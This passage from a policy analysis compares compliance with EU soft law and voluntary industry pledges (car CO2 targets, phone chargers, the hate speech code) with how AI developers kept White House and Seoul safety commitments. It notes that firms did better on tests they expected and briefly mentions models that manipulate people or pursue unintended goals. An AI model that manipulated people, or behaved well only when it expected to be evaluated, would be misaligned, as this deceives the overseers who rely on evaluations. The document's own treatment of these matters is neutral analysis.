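Darvas also cites a comparison with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries that gives its members economic advice too. EU countries were no more likely to follow the EU's recommendations, which their own governments had adopted in the Council, than the advice that the OECD issued on its own.

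### Stronger surveillance and pressure from markets

The EU treats some of these recommendations more strictly than others. Under a procedure introduced in 2011, the Commission decides each year whether a country has no serious economic imbalances, some imbalances or excessive ones. Countries with imbalances face closer monitoring, and a euro-area country with excessive imbalances can in theory face financial sanctions.

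Between 2013 and 2015, countries with excessive imbalances scored better than average on following EU recommendations, but their scores then fell faster than everyone else's. Wolff and Efstathiou used a statistical model to test whether the procedure's legal pressure led countries to do more of what the EU recommended. After accounting for economic and political conditions, they found no significant effect in their main results. Countries with excessive imbalances also did not do significantly better than those with ordinary imbalances. A few alternative versions of the model showed some benefit, as did an earlier Commission analysis that covered only 2014 and 2015.

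This is weak evidence against sanctions as such, because the closer monitoring that failed was backed by a penalty that had never been used. When Wolff and Efstathiou wrote, the EU had never opened the stage of the procedure that could lead to a financial penalty, and governments may well have concluded that it never would.

Economic trouble seems to have mattered more. Countries with larger budget deficits, or larger deficits in their trade and payments with the rest of the world, were more likely to follow recommendations. The effect was modest. When a country's budget deficit was larger by 1 per cent of GDP, its chance of making "some progress" was 2 or 3 percentage points higher. Countries also did more when they faced more pressure from financial markets, as measured by their estimated risk of default within a year. But this effect disappeared when the researchers instead used the price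 of insuring a country's debt for five years.

The model leaves most of the variation unexplained, scoring only 8 per cent on a standard measure of fit. Nearly all the significant results disappear when it controls for fixed differences between countries. Still, compliance fell as the debt crisis eased, as one would expect if governments had acted partly out of fear, in this case of their lenders rather than of new legislation.

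In *EU policy recommendations*, a shorter account of the same research, Efstathiou and Wolff (2019) doubt that stronger legal procedures would have much effect on national governments. They would prefer the EU to communicate its advice more clearly, because people in the countries concerned often do not notice it. If so, ignoring a recommendation does little harm to a government's reputation.

### Did money help?

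In 2021 the EU began to pay for reform on a large scale through the Recovery and Resilience Facility, a pandemic recovery fund of about €650 billion in grants and loans. To receive money, each government had to write a plan of reforms and investments that addressed all or a significant part of the problems identified in the EU's recommendations to it, mainly those of 2019 and 2020. The Commission then paid in instalments as the country met the plan's milestones.

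The payments were conditional, so this was no longer soft law alone. But it was a good test of whether a large reward would make governments act on advice they had been ignoring.

The Commission gave every plan an A for addressing the recommendations. Darvas examined what governments then did, using the Commission's own grades on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores rose considerably during the pandemic, mostly because the EU gave easier recommendations. In 2020 it told almost every country to "take all necessary measures to effectively address the pandemic", which governments were already trying to do.

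In 2021, when the recommendations dealt only with budgets, governments acted less on the harder ones. Countries in good financial health were advised to keep supporting their economies, and weaker ones to use the new EU money for investment and limit their other spending. Governments scored an average of 0.83 on this advice. They scored 0.67 for pursuing prudent budgets once conditions allowed, 0.59 for increasing investment, and 0.39 for structural reforms to put public finances on a sound long-term footing.

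Governments improved little in the difficult areas. A year after receiving the 2022 and 2023 recommendations, they scored 0.25 on taxation and 0.43 on the business environment. The business score was up from 0.35 for the 2017 and 2018 recommendations, which Darvas calls a notable increase, but scores for labour markets, taxation and governance hardly moved.

These figures are an imperfect test of whether the money helped, because most countries' original plans had to address only the 2019 and 2020 recommendations. But those recommendations did not score especially well either. By 2024, after four or five years, their average scores were just above 0.5 for business and labour markets and below 0.5 in the other main areas.

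### Why the Commission's figures look better

The European Commission's *Implementation of the Recovery and Resilience Facility* (2025) gives a more favourable account. By June 2025 governments had made at least "some progress" on 79 per cent of the 2019 and 2020 recommendations, compared with 62 per cent of those from 2015 and 2016 after the same amount of time. The Commission attributes the 17-point increase partly to the fund's incentives. It found improvement in every policy area except housing, with gains of 29 points on the business environment and 22 points on tax administration and evasion.

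Darvas and the Commission use the same grades, so their disagreement is mostly about how to combine them. The Commission counts how many recommendations reach at least "some progress", whereas Darvas takes an average. If 79 recommendations out of 100 reached exactly "some progress" and the other 21 only "limited progress", the Commission would report a success rate of 79 per cent and Darvas a score of 0.45.

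They also measure progress over different periods. Darvas's figures of 0.25 and 0.43 are for progress after one year, while the Commission's 79 per cent is for progress after five or six. Much of that progress would have come with time anyway. The European Commission's *NextGenerationEU* reports that the share of the 2019 and 2020 recommendations with at least "some progress" rose from 52 per cent in 2021 to 75 per cent in 2024, but that rise has no comparison group. The comparison with the 2015 and 2016 recommendations is better because both sets had equal time.

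However, it does not make them equally difficult. Much of the 2020 advice was about fighting the pandemic, protecting incomes and jobs, and keeping firms supplied with cash. This probably raised the Commission's figures for health, employment and access to finance as well as for budgets. Emergency advice is a less likely explanation for the 22-point gain on tax administration and evasion. The money probably did speed up some reforms, but its effect was probably smaller than 17 points.

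The European Court of Auditors' *Labour market reforms in the national recovery and resilience plans* (2025) found "some results, but not sufficient to address structural challenges". According to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors gives mixed assessment of effectiveness of reforms*, the labour market reforms addressed 40 per cent of the individual requests fully or largely, and another 26 per cent marginally. They did not address the remaining third or so, although all the plans had received an A rating.

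A later audit looked at the business environment. Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors gives mixed assessment of Next Generation EU's contribution* reports 157 reforms and 254 investments in response to 82 recommendations, backed by close to €110 billion of EU money. Poland Insight's *EU recovery funds still falling short in supporting European businesses* reports that most of the reforms were late and that only a small share of the completed ones had produced tangible results.

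### Plans that governments could rewrite

Governments met their own milestones far more often than they acted on the recommendations. By August 2025, the European Commission had suspended only 21 milestones and targets, or 0.8 per cent of those it had assessed. But governments had helped to choose these milestones and could ask to change them. In June 2025, the Commission urged them to remove any measure they were not certain to finish by the 31 August 2026 deadline.

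Eight countries gave up part of their loans from the EU's Recovery and Resilience Facility, which raised the share of the whole fund that the Commission had paid out from 60.5 to 68.3 per cent, according to *Recovery and Resilience Dialogue with the European Commission* (De Lemos, Loi and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the European Parliament. Spain's share rose from 44 to 70 per cent without any additional payment. Governments cited "administrative simplification" as the reason for 15 per cent of amendments to their plans before June 2025 and 57 per cent afterwards.

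De Lemos and colleagues also summarise research by Miró and Fernández-Pasarín, who studied revisions to the plans between 2021 and 2024. They found that the Commission accepted some changes that governments wanted for domestic political reasons, and they conclude that the plans' contractual commitment was more an aspiration than a legal reality. A count of broken promises would leave out these changes, and it would also leave out cases where an AI developer lowered a standard in its safety framework before it had to meet it.

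### What governments already wanted

The governments' own politics shaped the plans. Borghetto and colleagues compared the plans of France, Germany, Italy and Spain with the election manifestos of the parties in power. About half of the reforms in each plan matched what those parties had already promised. The EU money may have made these reforms quicker or larger, but the parties already supported them.

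Hungary is the clearest case of a government that did not want the reforms the EU was paying for. The Commission required it to meet 27 rule-of-law milestones before it could receive regular payments. At the end of January 2026 they were still unmet, and Hungary had received only the advance available before any milestones were met. The EU withheld the rest, as it had said it would, and the government went without most of its allocation rather than make the reforms.

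EU soft law on migrant integration had similar results. From 2007 the European Integration Fund gave governments money and non-binding guidelines for this work. How closely governments followed the guidelines depended mainly on their own preferences, though civil society groups could constrain them. The funding did not move governments towards the EU's position. The comparison covers only a few countries, so the result is imprecise, but it is still useful because governments disagree strongly about integration and deep compliance would be easy to recognise.

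Money may be better at keeping a reform going than at starting one. In another study that De Lemos and colleagues summarise, Bokhorst and Capati followed the recovery plans of Italy, Slovakia and the Netherlands through changes of government. The new governments did not fully reverse the reforms. The effect was strongest in Italy, where the plan was so large that abandoning it would have been very expensive, and weakest in the Netherlands, where politicians mostly saw it as a nuisance.

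### The newest figures

The Commission's June 2026 review covers the recommendations governments received in July 2025. Governments had fully implemented 3 per cent of them, made "some progress" on 40 per cent and "limited progress" on 42 per cent, and done nothing about 8 per cent. They must have made "substantial progress" on the remaining 7 per cent. The average score on Wolff and Efstathiou's scale is about 39 out of 100.

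The European Commission calls this "good progress" and broadly stable from the year before. The figure covers only one year, so it isn't comparable with the 79 per cent for 2019 and 2020. The 2025 list was also difficult in some respects, because the Commission drew it up from recommendations still outstanding from earlier years. Governments did best on private debt and insolvency and on budget rules. Financial services, the best area between 2013 and 2018, was among the weakest, which suggests that much of the earlier success was due to the banking crisis.

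Vague wording may also affect the scores, because it is hard to tell whether a country has complied with a request that could mean several things. The European Court of Auditors plans to report in 2027 on whether the recommendations are clear and specific enough.

The recovery fund must make its last payments by 31 December 2026. De Lemos and colleagues warn that a government could then undo a reform without consequences, because the fund's rules set no penalty for reversals after the final assessment. For the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, the Commission has proposed to link money to recommendations again and to check for reversals for at least five years after each payment. In the meantime, it has asked every government to keep the reforms in place, through another non-binding recommendation (*Questions and answers on the 2026 European Semester Spring Package*, European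 Commission, 2026).

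## What happened when companies made voluntary promises to the EU?

The EU has also accepted voluntary promises from companies. These promises are more like the AI commitments than anything the EU has asked of governments. For three of them, there are figures showing which companies did what. Carmakers promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions, phone makers promised to adopt a common charger, and social media companies promised to deal quickly with reports of hate speech.

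### The carmakers' promise

In March 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 g of carbon dioxide (CO2) per km by 2008. That was about a quarter less than their 1995 average of 186 g. ACEA's members included BMW, Fiat, Ford, Renault and Volkswagen. The Japanese and Korean associations, JAMA and KAMA, accepted the same target for 2009. The three associations' members sold about 90 per cent of the EU's new cars, according to DieselNet's summary of the agreements, *EU*.

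The carmakers agreed to a numerical target, a deadline and a laboratory test for measuring emissions. No AI commitment is as precise. The Commission and ACEA monitored progress together, and the Commission published the results every year.

However, ACEA's members had to reach the target collectively. If a company with a tenth of the association's sales cut its own average by 10 g, the collective average would fall by only 1 g. The main demand on individual companies was much easier to meet. By 2000 they had to introduce models that emitted 120 g or less, but they could still sell as many large cars as they liked.

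ACEA beat its interim target for 2003, a range of 165 to 170 g. Reaching that range from the 1995 level required cuts of 2 to 2.6 g a year. Reaching 140 g by 2008 would then require cuts of 5 or 6 g a year, so the agreement left the harder part until last. Over the next three years, ACEA's average fell by less than 3 g in total.

| Average emissions of new cars (g of CO2 per km) | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
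|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACEA | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 157.0 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| JAMA | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 159.5 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
| KAMA | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 161.1 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

ACEA reached 152.3 g in 2008, having made about three quarters of the cut it had promised. JAMA and KAMA also missed their 2009 target, by only 2.6 and 1.8 g. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) describes them as "very close".

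The extra year explains much of the difference. In 2008 all three associations averaged between 151 and 154 g, so JAMA and KAMA would have missed the target by about as much as ACEA if they had shared its deadline. But JAMA and KAMA started with higher emissions and cut them by more. Between 2000 and 2009 JAMA's average fell by 37 g and KAMA's by 42 g, compared with 24 g for ACEA.

### Did the coming law speed carmakers up?

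By 2006 it was quite clear that ACEA would miss its target, according to *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by T&E, an environmental group that tracked the carmakers' progress. In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would legislate. The Council and the European Parliament agreed in December 2008 on a binding average of 130 g by 2015.

Emissions fell much faster once the law was coming. ACEA's average fell by about 1.7 g a year between 2000 and 2007 and by about 6 g a year between 2007 and 2009. Over the same periods, JAMA's annual reduction grew from 2.9 to 8.5 g and KAMA's from 3.3 to 9.7 g.

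The law changed in the same years that a recession made buyers more careful and several governments introduced scrappage schemes, which paid people to replace an old car with a new one. The European Commission thinks both may have contributed. Average weight, engine power and engine size all fell slightly in 2009, as one would expect if people were buying smaller cars.

The year 2008 is a cleaner test than 2009 because the recession took hold only in its second half and government subsidies for new cars were not yet widespread. T&E calculates that car sales in the 15 older member states were less than 7 per cent below their ten-year average. ACEA's emissions still fell by 4.7 g that year, almost three times the earlier rate.

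But 2008 also brought record oil prices, and several countries had begun to tax cars according to their CO2 emissions. T&E lists both, alongside the coming law, as reasons carmakers launched fuel-saving ranges such as Volkswagen's BlueMotion and Ford's Econetic. The law probably caused some of the acceleration, but these figures cannot show how much. Carmakers could bring out more efficient cars fairly quickly when they had a reason to, which suggests that a lack of technical ability was not the main obstacle.

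The binding rules were not especially strict at first. They required 65 per cent of new cars to meet the 130 g standard in 2012, and by 2009 the cleanest 65 per cent already averaged less than that. The voluntary agreement of 1998 had mentioned a possible extension to 120 g by 2012, so the binding rules gave carmakers a looser target and a later date than the ones they had discussed before.

All these figures also come from laboratory tests. Cars emit more CO2 on the road than in the test, and this gap widened considerably after the targets became binding, partly because manufacturers took advantage of loose test rules. Some of the measured improvement under the law therefore did not occur on the road. A legal penalty gives a company a stronger reason to meet a target, but also a stronger reason to manipulate the measurement.

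### A charger agreement that suited Apple

In 2009 there were about 30 types of phone charger on the market, and a new phone often came with one that fitted few other phones. The Commission helped the main manufacturers negotiate a memorandum of understanding, in which they agreed to use a common connector based on micro-USB. In a June 2009 statement, Günter Verheugen, then a vice-president of the Commission, welcomed this as self-regulation and said that the Commission saw no need for a law (quoted in Innocenti and Peitz, 2022, *A Common Charger for Electronic Devices in the EU*). The manufacturers therefore escaped the threat of legislation before they had changed any phones.

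Most phone makers kept their promises. The number of charger types fell from 30 to three, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021), and phone makers adopted the common connector almost everywhere in the world. Compliance needed little monitoring because anyone could see which socket a phone had.

Apple was the exception and never switched to micro-USB. The memorandum let manufacturers keep their own charging connectors if an adaptor was available, so Apple could take part without redesigning the iPhone. A simple compliance rate would count this as a success, even though customers who owned an iPhone and another brand of phone still needed two chargers or an adaptor.

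Apple had more to lose from a common charger than its rivals did. iPhone owners had to buy chargers that Apple supplied or licensed, and Apple earned money from the licences. Innocenti and Peitz also draw on economic models in which a company with a large enough quality advantage may prefer to make its products incompatible with everyone else's. A shared charger was convenient for a smaller brand's customers and cost the brand little.

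The same thing happened after the memorandum expired in 2014. In March 2018 the industry produced a new one, based on the USB-C connector. Under its terms, a cable complied if one end had a USB-C plug, even if the other had the manufacturer's own connector. The Commission had already found the drafts unsatisfactory because they did not end the incompatibility and left out devices other than phones. Some members of the European Parliament complained about "vetoes of strong market players". The EU eventually made USB-C compulsory by law.

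The number of charger types fell from 30 to three after the 2009 memorandum, but nobody can observe how many would have disappeared without it. Apple's competitors later moved together from micro-USB to USB-C, which did not exist in 2009, so they evidently saw some advantage in sharing a connector. The memorandum also aimed to let people buy a phone without a new charger, but only a handful of companies offered that.

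The loose wording may have had the advantage of leaving manufacturers free to adopt newer connectors. Innocenti and Peitz ask whether phones would still use micro-USB today if the EU had made it compulsory in 2009. But a voluntary agreement that needs the least willing company's consent will tend to require very little of that company. The Seoul commitments, which let each developer set its own risk thresholds, may have the same weakness.

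### How the EU tested the hate speech code

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed on a three-page code of conduct with the Commission. Their main promise was to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove the content if it was illegal or broke their own rules. Eight more services joined later, including Instagram and TikTok.

The code covered content that was already a crime under national laws against inciting violence or hatred, so the companies were not accepting a new standard for speech. The code added a deadline and, within a few months, a test.

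In this test, outsiders checked each company's behaviour with a common method, and the AI commitments have nothing like it. Michalon (2025) describes the test in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*. For about six weeks, anti-racism groups and similar organisations looked for posts they considered illegal and reported them through the buttons available to any user. If the company ignored a report, they sent it again through a channel for "trusted flaggers", the expert organisations whose reports a platform has agreed to prioritise. They recorded whether the company removed the post, how long it took and whether it replied. The Commission then published the results for each company.

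In the first round, at the end of 2016, twelve organisations sent 600 reports, and the companies removed 28 per cent of the reported posts (European Commission, 2016). In the seventh round, in spring 2022, 36 organisations sent 3,634 reports.

| Results published | All companies | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28% | 28% | 49% | 19% |
| May 2017 | 59% | 67% | 66% | 37% |
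| January 2018 | 70% | 80% | 75% | 46% |
| February 2019 | 72% | 82% | 85% | 44% |
| June 2020 | 71% | 88% | 80% | 36% |
| October 2021 | 63% | 70% | 59% | 50% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 69% | 90% | 45% |

These removal rates come from the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) and the Commission's earlier announcements. Companies also became faster, answering 40 per cent of reports within 24 hours in the first round and reviewing 90.4 per cent within 24 hours by 2020.

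Much of the improvement came while the Commission was threatening to legislate. Agence Europe's *Online hate speech, less likelihood of EU rules for Internet giants* reported in January 2018 that the Commission had warned several times that it would legislate if the voluntary approach failed. That month, after the third round, Justice Commissioner Věra Jourová congratulated the companies and said that further legislation was "not likely", according to The Brussels Times' *Fight against illegal hate speech shows improvement*. Removal rates then levelled off at just over 70 per cent. This fits with companies having responded to the threat, but they may simply have dealt with the clear cases and been left with the ones they disputed. Review times kept improving for two more rounds, which the threat does not explain.

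### Why did the results get worse?

Between the 2020 and 2022 results, the share of reports that companies reviewed within 24 hours fell from 90.4 to 64.4 per cent, and the share of reported content they removed fell from 71 to 63.6 per cent. Only TikTok reviewed reports faster in 2022 than in 2021, and only YouTube removed a larger share of the reported content.

Every company kept its promise to review a majority of reports within 24 hours. Twitter, the slowest, reviewed 54.3 per cent in that time. The code set no target for removals. The companies had promised to remove illegal content, but they did not always agree that a reported post was illegal. In 2022 Facebook disputed 15.5 per cent of the reports it received, Instagram 16.4 per cent and YouTube 3 per cent. The removal rate therefore partly reflects how often platforms and campaigners agree about the law.

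YouTube's rate went from 80 to 59 and then to 90 per cent in successive rounds, which disputes do not explain. Such changes suggest that the rate depended heavily on how a company moderated posts at the time, or on which posts the organisations happened to report. The overall average also depends on how the reports are divided among companies. In 2022 Twitter, which removed the smallest share of the posts reported to it, received 30 per cent of all reports.

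Commissioners responded to the fall by urging companies to spend enough on moderation. The timing suggests another explanation, since the EU was negotiating the Digital Services Act, a binding law on online platforms that entered into force in November 2022. Once a law is certain, companies can no longer prevent it by behaving well, so they have one less reason to keep voluntary promises.

Carmakers sped up in the same situation, but they faced a law with a numerical limit on the emissions they had promised to reduce, and they needed cleaner models ready in time. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users what happened to their reports, but not to remove a given percentage of reported posts. In 2022, the share of reports that received feedback rose from 60.3 to 66.4 per cent, while the removal rate rose by only about one point. Instagram answered 72.6 per cent of reports, up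 from 41.9, and TikTok 74.8 per cent, up from 28.7. Companies may have been preparing for the duties that were about to become binding and paying less attention to speed. That is a guess from a single round of results, but the same pattern would be worth watching for as AI laws approach.

Closer contact with campaigners did not prevent the decline. From 2017 the companies invited the organisations to yearly meetings in Dublin, and most of the groups Michalon surveyed in 2019 and 2022 thought the code had significantly or considerably improved their relations with the companies. If these discussions had changed how the companies saw their responsibilities, the results would probably have been steadier.

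### Did the companies know when they were being tested?

The main criticism of the test is that companies could tell when it was happening. The Commission told them roughly when to expect it, though not the exact dates, and they could also notice a sudden increase in reports from the organisations involved. "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments during the test, one participant told Michalon. A Commission official accepted that companies probably knew, but doubted that it affected their behaviour.

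From 2018, several groups of organisations ran their own EU-funded tests outside the official testing weeks, using much the same method. With few exceptions, companies removed less content within 24 hours in these tests than in the official ones. Results also varied widely between countries. In one project, platforms assessed 98 per cent of reports in Estonia and Slovakia but 2 per cent in Romania.

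In January 2023 the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinates many of these organisations, began a continuous test with 21 of them. According to INACH's *Fact sheet No. 10*, platforms had removed about 30 per cent of 19,486 reported posts and reviewed about 32 per cent within 24 hours. Both rates are about half those in the last official round.

The gap may exaggerate how much companies improved their behaviour for the official test, because the continuous test covered a later period, other organisations and a different mix of platforms. INACH also campaigns against online hate. But it noticed that Facebook and Instagram responded better to reports in the final period, which coincided with a separate monitoring exercise. The official figures probably show what companies can do when they expect someone to check, and overstate how well they handle ordinary users' reports.

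The same problem can arise in AI when a developer arranges for an outside evaluator to examine its model, because the developer knows about the test in advance. A good result then shows that the developer can meet the standard, but not what it does for the rest of the year.

### The revised code

The Commission called off the official round planned for 2023 while it negotiated a new version of the code with the companies. It made no public statement about the decision. A contact at the Commission told Michalon that the reason was the ongoing revision. A member of one of the monitoring organisations called it a "diplomatic" decision to avoid putting extra pressure on the companies. The organisations that had done the testing had no part in the negotiations.

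The revised code took effect in January 2025 within the Digital Services Act framework, and the largest platforms now face yearly independent audits of how they apply it. They must still review at least half of the reports from monitoring organisations within 24 hours. They also promise their "best efforts" to review two thirds, EUbusiness notes.

The first test under the new rules ran in November and December 2025. Companies removed 60.6 per cent of reported content and reviewed 57.7 per cent of reports within 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). On average, they met the firm commitment but fell short of the aspirational target. Neither figure is better than in 2022, though the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns that the method has changed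 too much to compare them.

One important change is in which cases count. Every company tested except X, formerly Twitter, considered a significant share of the reports disputed or mistaken. The organisations had apparently sent many of the mistaken reports through the wrong channel. TikTok received 362 reports, 241 of which count as valid in the Commission's results. TikTok removed 67.7 per cent of the content reported through ordinary channels and 83.8 per cent of the content reported through the designated ones.

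INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) gives lower figures for the same weeks, 61.6 per cent for ordinary reports to TikTok and 66.7 per cent for those from expert organisations. INACH's data leave out two of the organisations, which may explain part of the difference. The Commission and INACH differ more over YouTube. The Commission says the platforms kept their commitment to review most reports within a day, but INACH's members found no sign of any assessment for 74 per cent of their ordinary reports to YouTube.

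INACH finds that platforms did considerably better than the year before. However, *More Than Just Rules* (2026), its statement for the code's tenth anniversary, objects that the results leave out disputed cases and count geoblocking as removal. Geoblocking can satisfy a national law by hiding a post in one country, but the post stays visible elsewhere. The organisations often could not tell whether a company had deleted a post or only hidden it.

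Ordinary users may get much worse service than the official averages suggest. The Slovak organisation digiQ found in 2025 that platforms removed over 85 per cent of the illegal content it reported through expert channels, according to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. But Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess reports made through the channel open to everyone. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that handles users' disputes with platforms, also concluded that platforms systematically fail to enforce their own hate speech rules (Davies, 2026).

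The Commission now relies less on companies' goodwill. On 30 November 2026 it accepted Meta's commitments to simplify the reporting of illegal content on Facebook and Instagram, made them legally binding, and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

### Why companies kept some promises and missed others

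Cost explains the results best. Carmakers met the easy interim target and missed the hard final one. Phone makers changed a socket, while the company that would have lost money from the change negotiated a way out. Platforms reviewed more than half of reports within a day, which takes staff but does not threaten their business. No company in the three cases clearly accepted a large loss just because it had made a promise.

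Companies did not necessarily keep a promise because it was precise. The carmakers' target was the most exact of all, and ACEA missed it by 12 g. But the exact target made the failure undeniable, and T&E credits the recognition of that failure with inspiring the law. The charger memorandum specified the connector but exempted any company that did not want to use it, so the Commission had no breach to point to.

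Making companies individually answerable helped less than one might expect. The Commission published a separate score for each platform, yet Twitter removed less than half of the reported content in all seven rounds. Collective responsibility does not explain ACEA's failure very well either, because JAMA and KAMA also had collective targets and cut emissions faster. Still, the Commission's monitoring system for the voluntary agreement could not provide the data it wanted on how far each manufacturer was from the new legal limits. Individual carmakers did face some outside scrutiny, because T&E published yearly reports on the major manufacturers' progress.

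Whoever controlled the measurement strongly influenced the result. Platforms generally performed better in the official tests, whose approximate dates they knew, and their figures look better when disputed reports are excluded. Carmakers later found ways to do better in laboratory tests than on the road. These tests at least used methods that the companies did not choose alone, which the Seoul commitments do not require.

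## Have AI developers kept their commitments so far?

AI developers have kept many of the promises that were easy to keep. The hardest one to keep is the promise to stop work on a model that they cannot make safe, and the leading companies weakened it before it was publicly tested. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down for a while, though no earlier promise clearly required them to.

### Scores for the White House commitments

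Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments, using what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately applied the 30 yes-or-no tests to every company and gave a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest, many of which were difficult because the commitments are vague.

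On average, companies passed 53 per cent of the tests. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models and their risks | 64% |
| Research harms to society | 55% |
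| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Attack models to find flaws | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, passing two of the three tests. The average was 17 per cent, with Palantir counted as scoring zero. One of the paper's tables instead lists Palantir with full marks, which would raise the average to 23 per cent.

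A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had kept that part of its promise, though it may have done so. Wang and colleagues used only companies' own disclosures, so a company that has excellent security but never discusses it scores the same as one with no security. Companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their weights, and some signatories hardly develop models of their own.

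High scores can also mislead. Companies that make no AI-generated audio or images automatically passed the tests on marking them, while the eight that do averaged 84 per cent. All 16 companies passed a test on joining a forum for sharing information because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

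Public reporting is the fairest test of whether the companies kept their commitments, because it is the only one of the eight commitments that required them to publish anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported the results of their safety evaluations.

### Did the promises change anything?

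The study cannot answer this question because it has no scores from before the companies signed and no comparison with similar companies that never signed. Part of the search also covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first signatures, so some of the conduct that earned points may predate the commitments.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. The first group's two extra months can hardly explain such a large gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that that group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

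The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes advice on meeting such commitments. But its members are also the largest developers and the most vocal about safety, so they might have scored well without joining.

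A less detailed review by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä had reached similar conclusions in 2024. She asked the first seven signatories what they had done and got answers from six. She found progress on testing and watermarking, but less evidence that the companies were sharing information or letting outsiders report problems.

Companies have also assessed themselves. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page, last updated in July 2026, on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended an earlier version as an example for other companies, but noted that it does not show whether Anthropic meets any standard other than its own.

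### Which companies published a safety framework?

If xAI's draft counts, ten of the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by the deadline, the French summit in February 2025. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of that month.

Five companies are unlikely to have published their policies within the same ten days by chance, and this timing is probably the best evidence that a voluntary commitment has changed what AI developers do. But writing a policy takes a large company little effort, and the deadline may have affected only when they published.

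The companies that missed the deadline had still not published a framework by December 2025. That month, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed frameworks from the same ten companies and from Magic and Nvidia, which had joined the commitments later. It listed none from IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. By then, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. The number was still 12 in March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Some laws now require such documents, so future ones will be weaker evidence of voluntary compliance.

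METR also found that all 12 policies describe safeguards for released models and some way of holding the company to account. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

The Seoul signatories promised to halt both the development and the release of a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Only six of the 16 original signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had a policy that set thresholds and covered both halting development and halting release. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development, and Cohere had neither.

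METR recorded whether each element was present, and some of those present are weak. xAI's policy lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Meta's thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model could fall back under the threshold if a rival released an equally dangerous one. Cohere's policy mostly covers harms such as insecure code and illegal discrimination, although the Seoul commitments were about severe risks.

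### OpenAI and Google DeepMind make room for rivals

Developers can also weaken their frameworks after publishing them, which the Seoul commitments allow. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all changed their frameworks so that their actions can depend on what their rivals do.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, let the company deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or below. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI deploy a highly capable model once its risks are "sufficiently minimized" (quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). OpenAI also announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

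OpenAI attached conditions to adjusting its safety requirements in response to a rival's release. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, admit the adjustment publicly, check that it did not add much to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that holding back its own system prevents less harm once a dangerous one is available elsewhere.

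That is true, but the clause lets the least careful developer loosen the rules for everyone else. OpenAI would also judge for itself how much risk it was adding. Williams and Freund warn that a similar clause at Anthropic gives the company a reason to argue that its added risk is small even when it is not.

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, said only that the company might put a model on hold until it had adequate safeguards. The second version, published in February 2025, presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did something similar. Google DeepMind argued that one developer's security does little for society if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another.

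Some changes broadened the frameworks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added two risks to its framework: models that manipulate people and models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. OpenAI had done the opposite on manipulation in April, when it dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic made the firmest promise of the three and then withdrew it most openly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set up AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic later called the policy "a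 public commitment" not to train or deploy any model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

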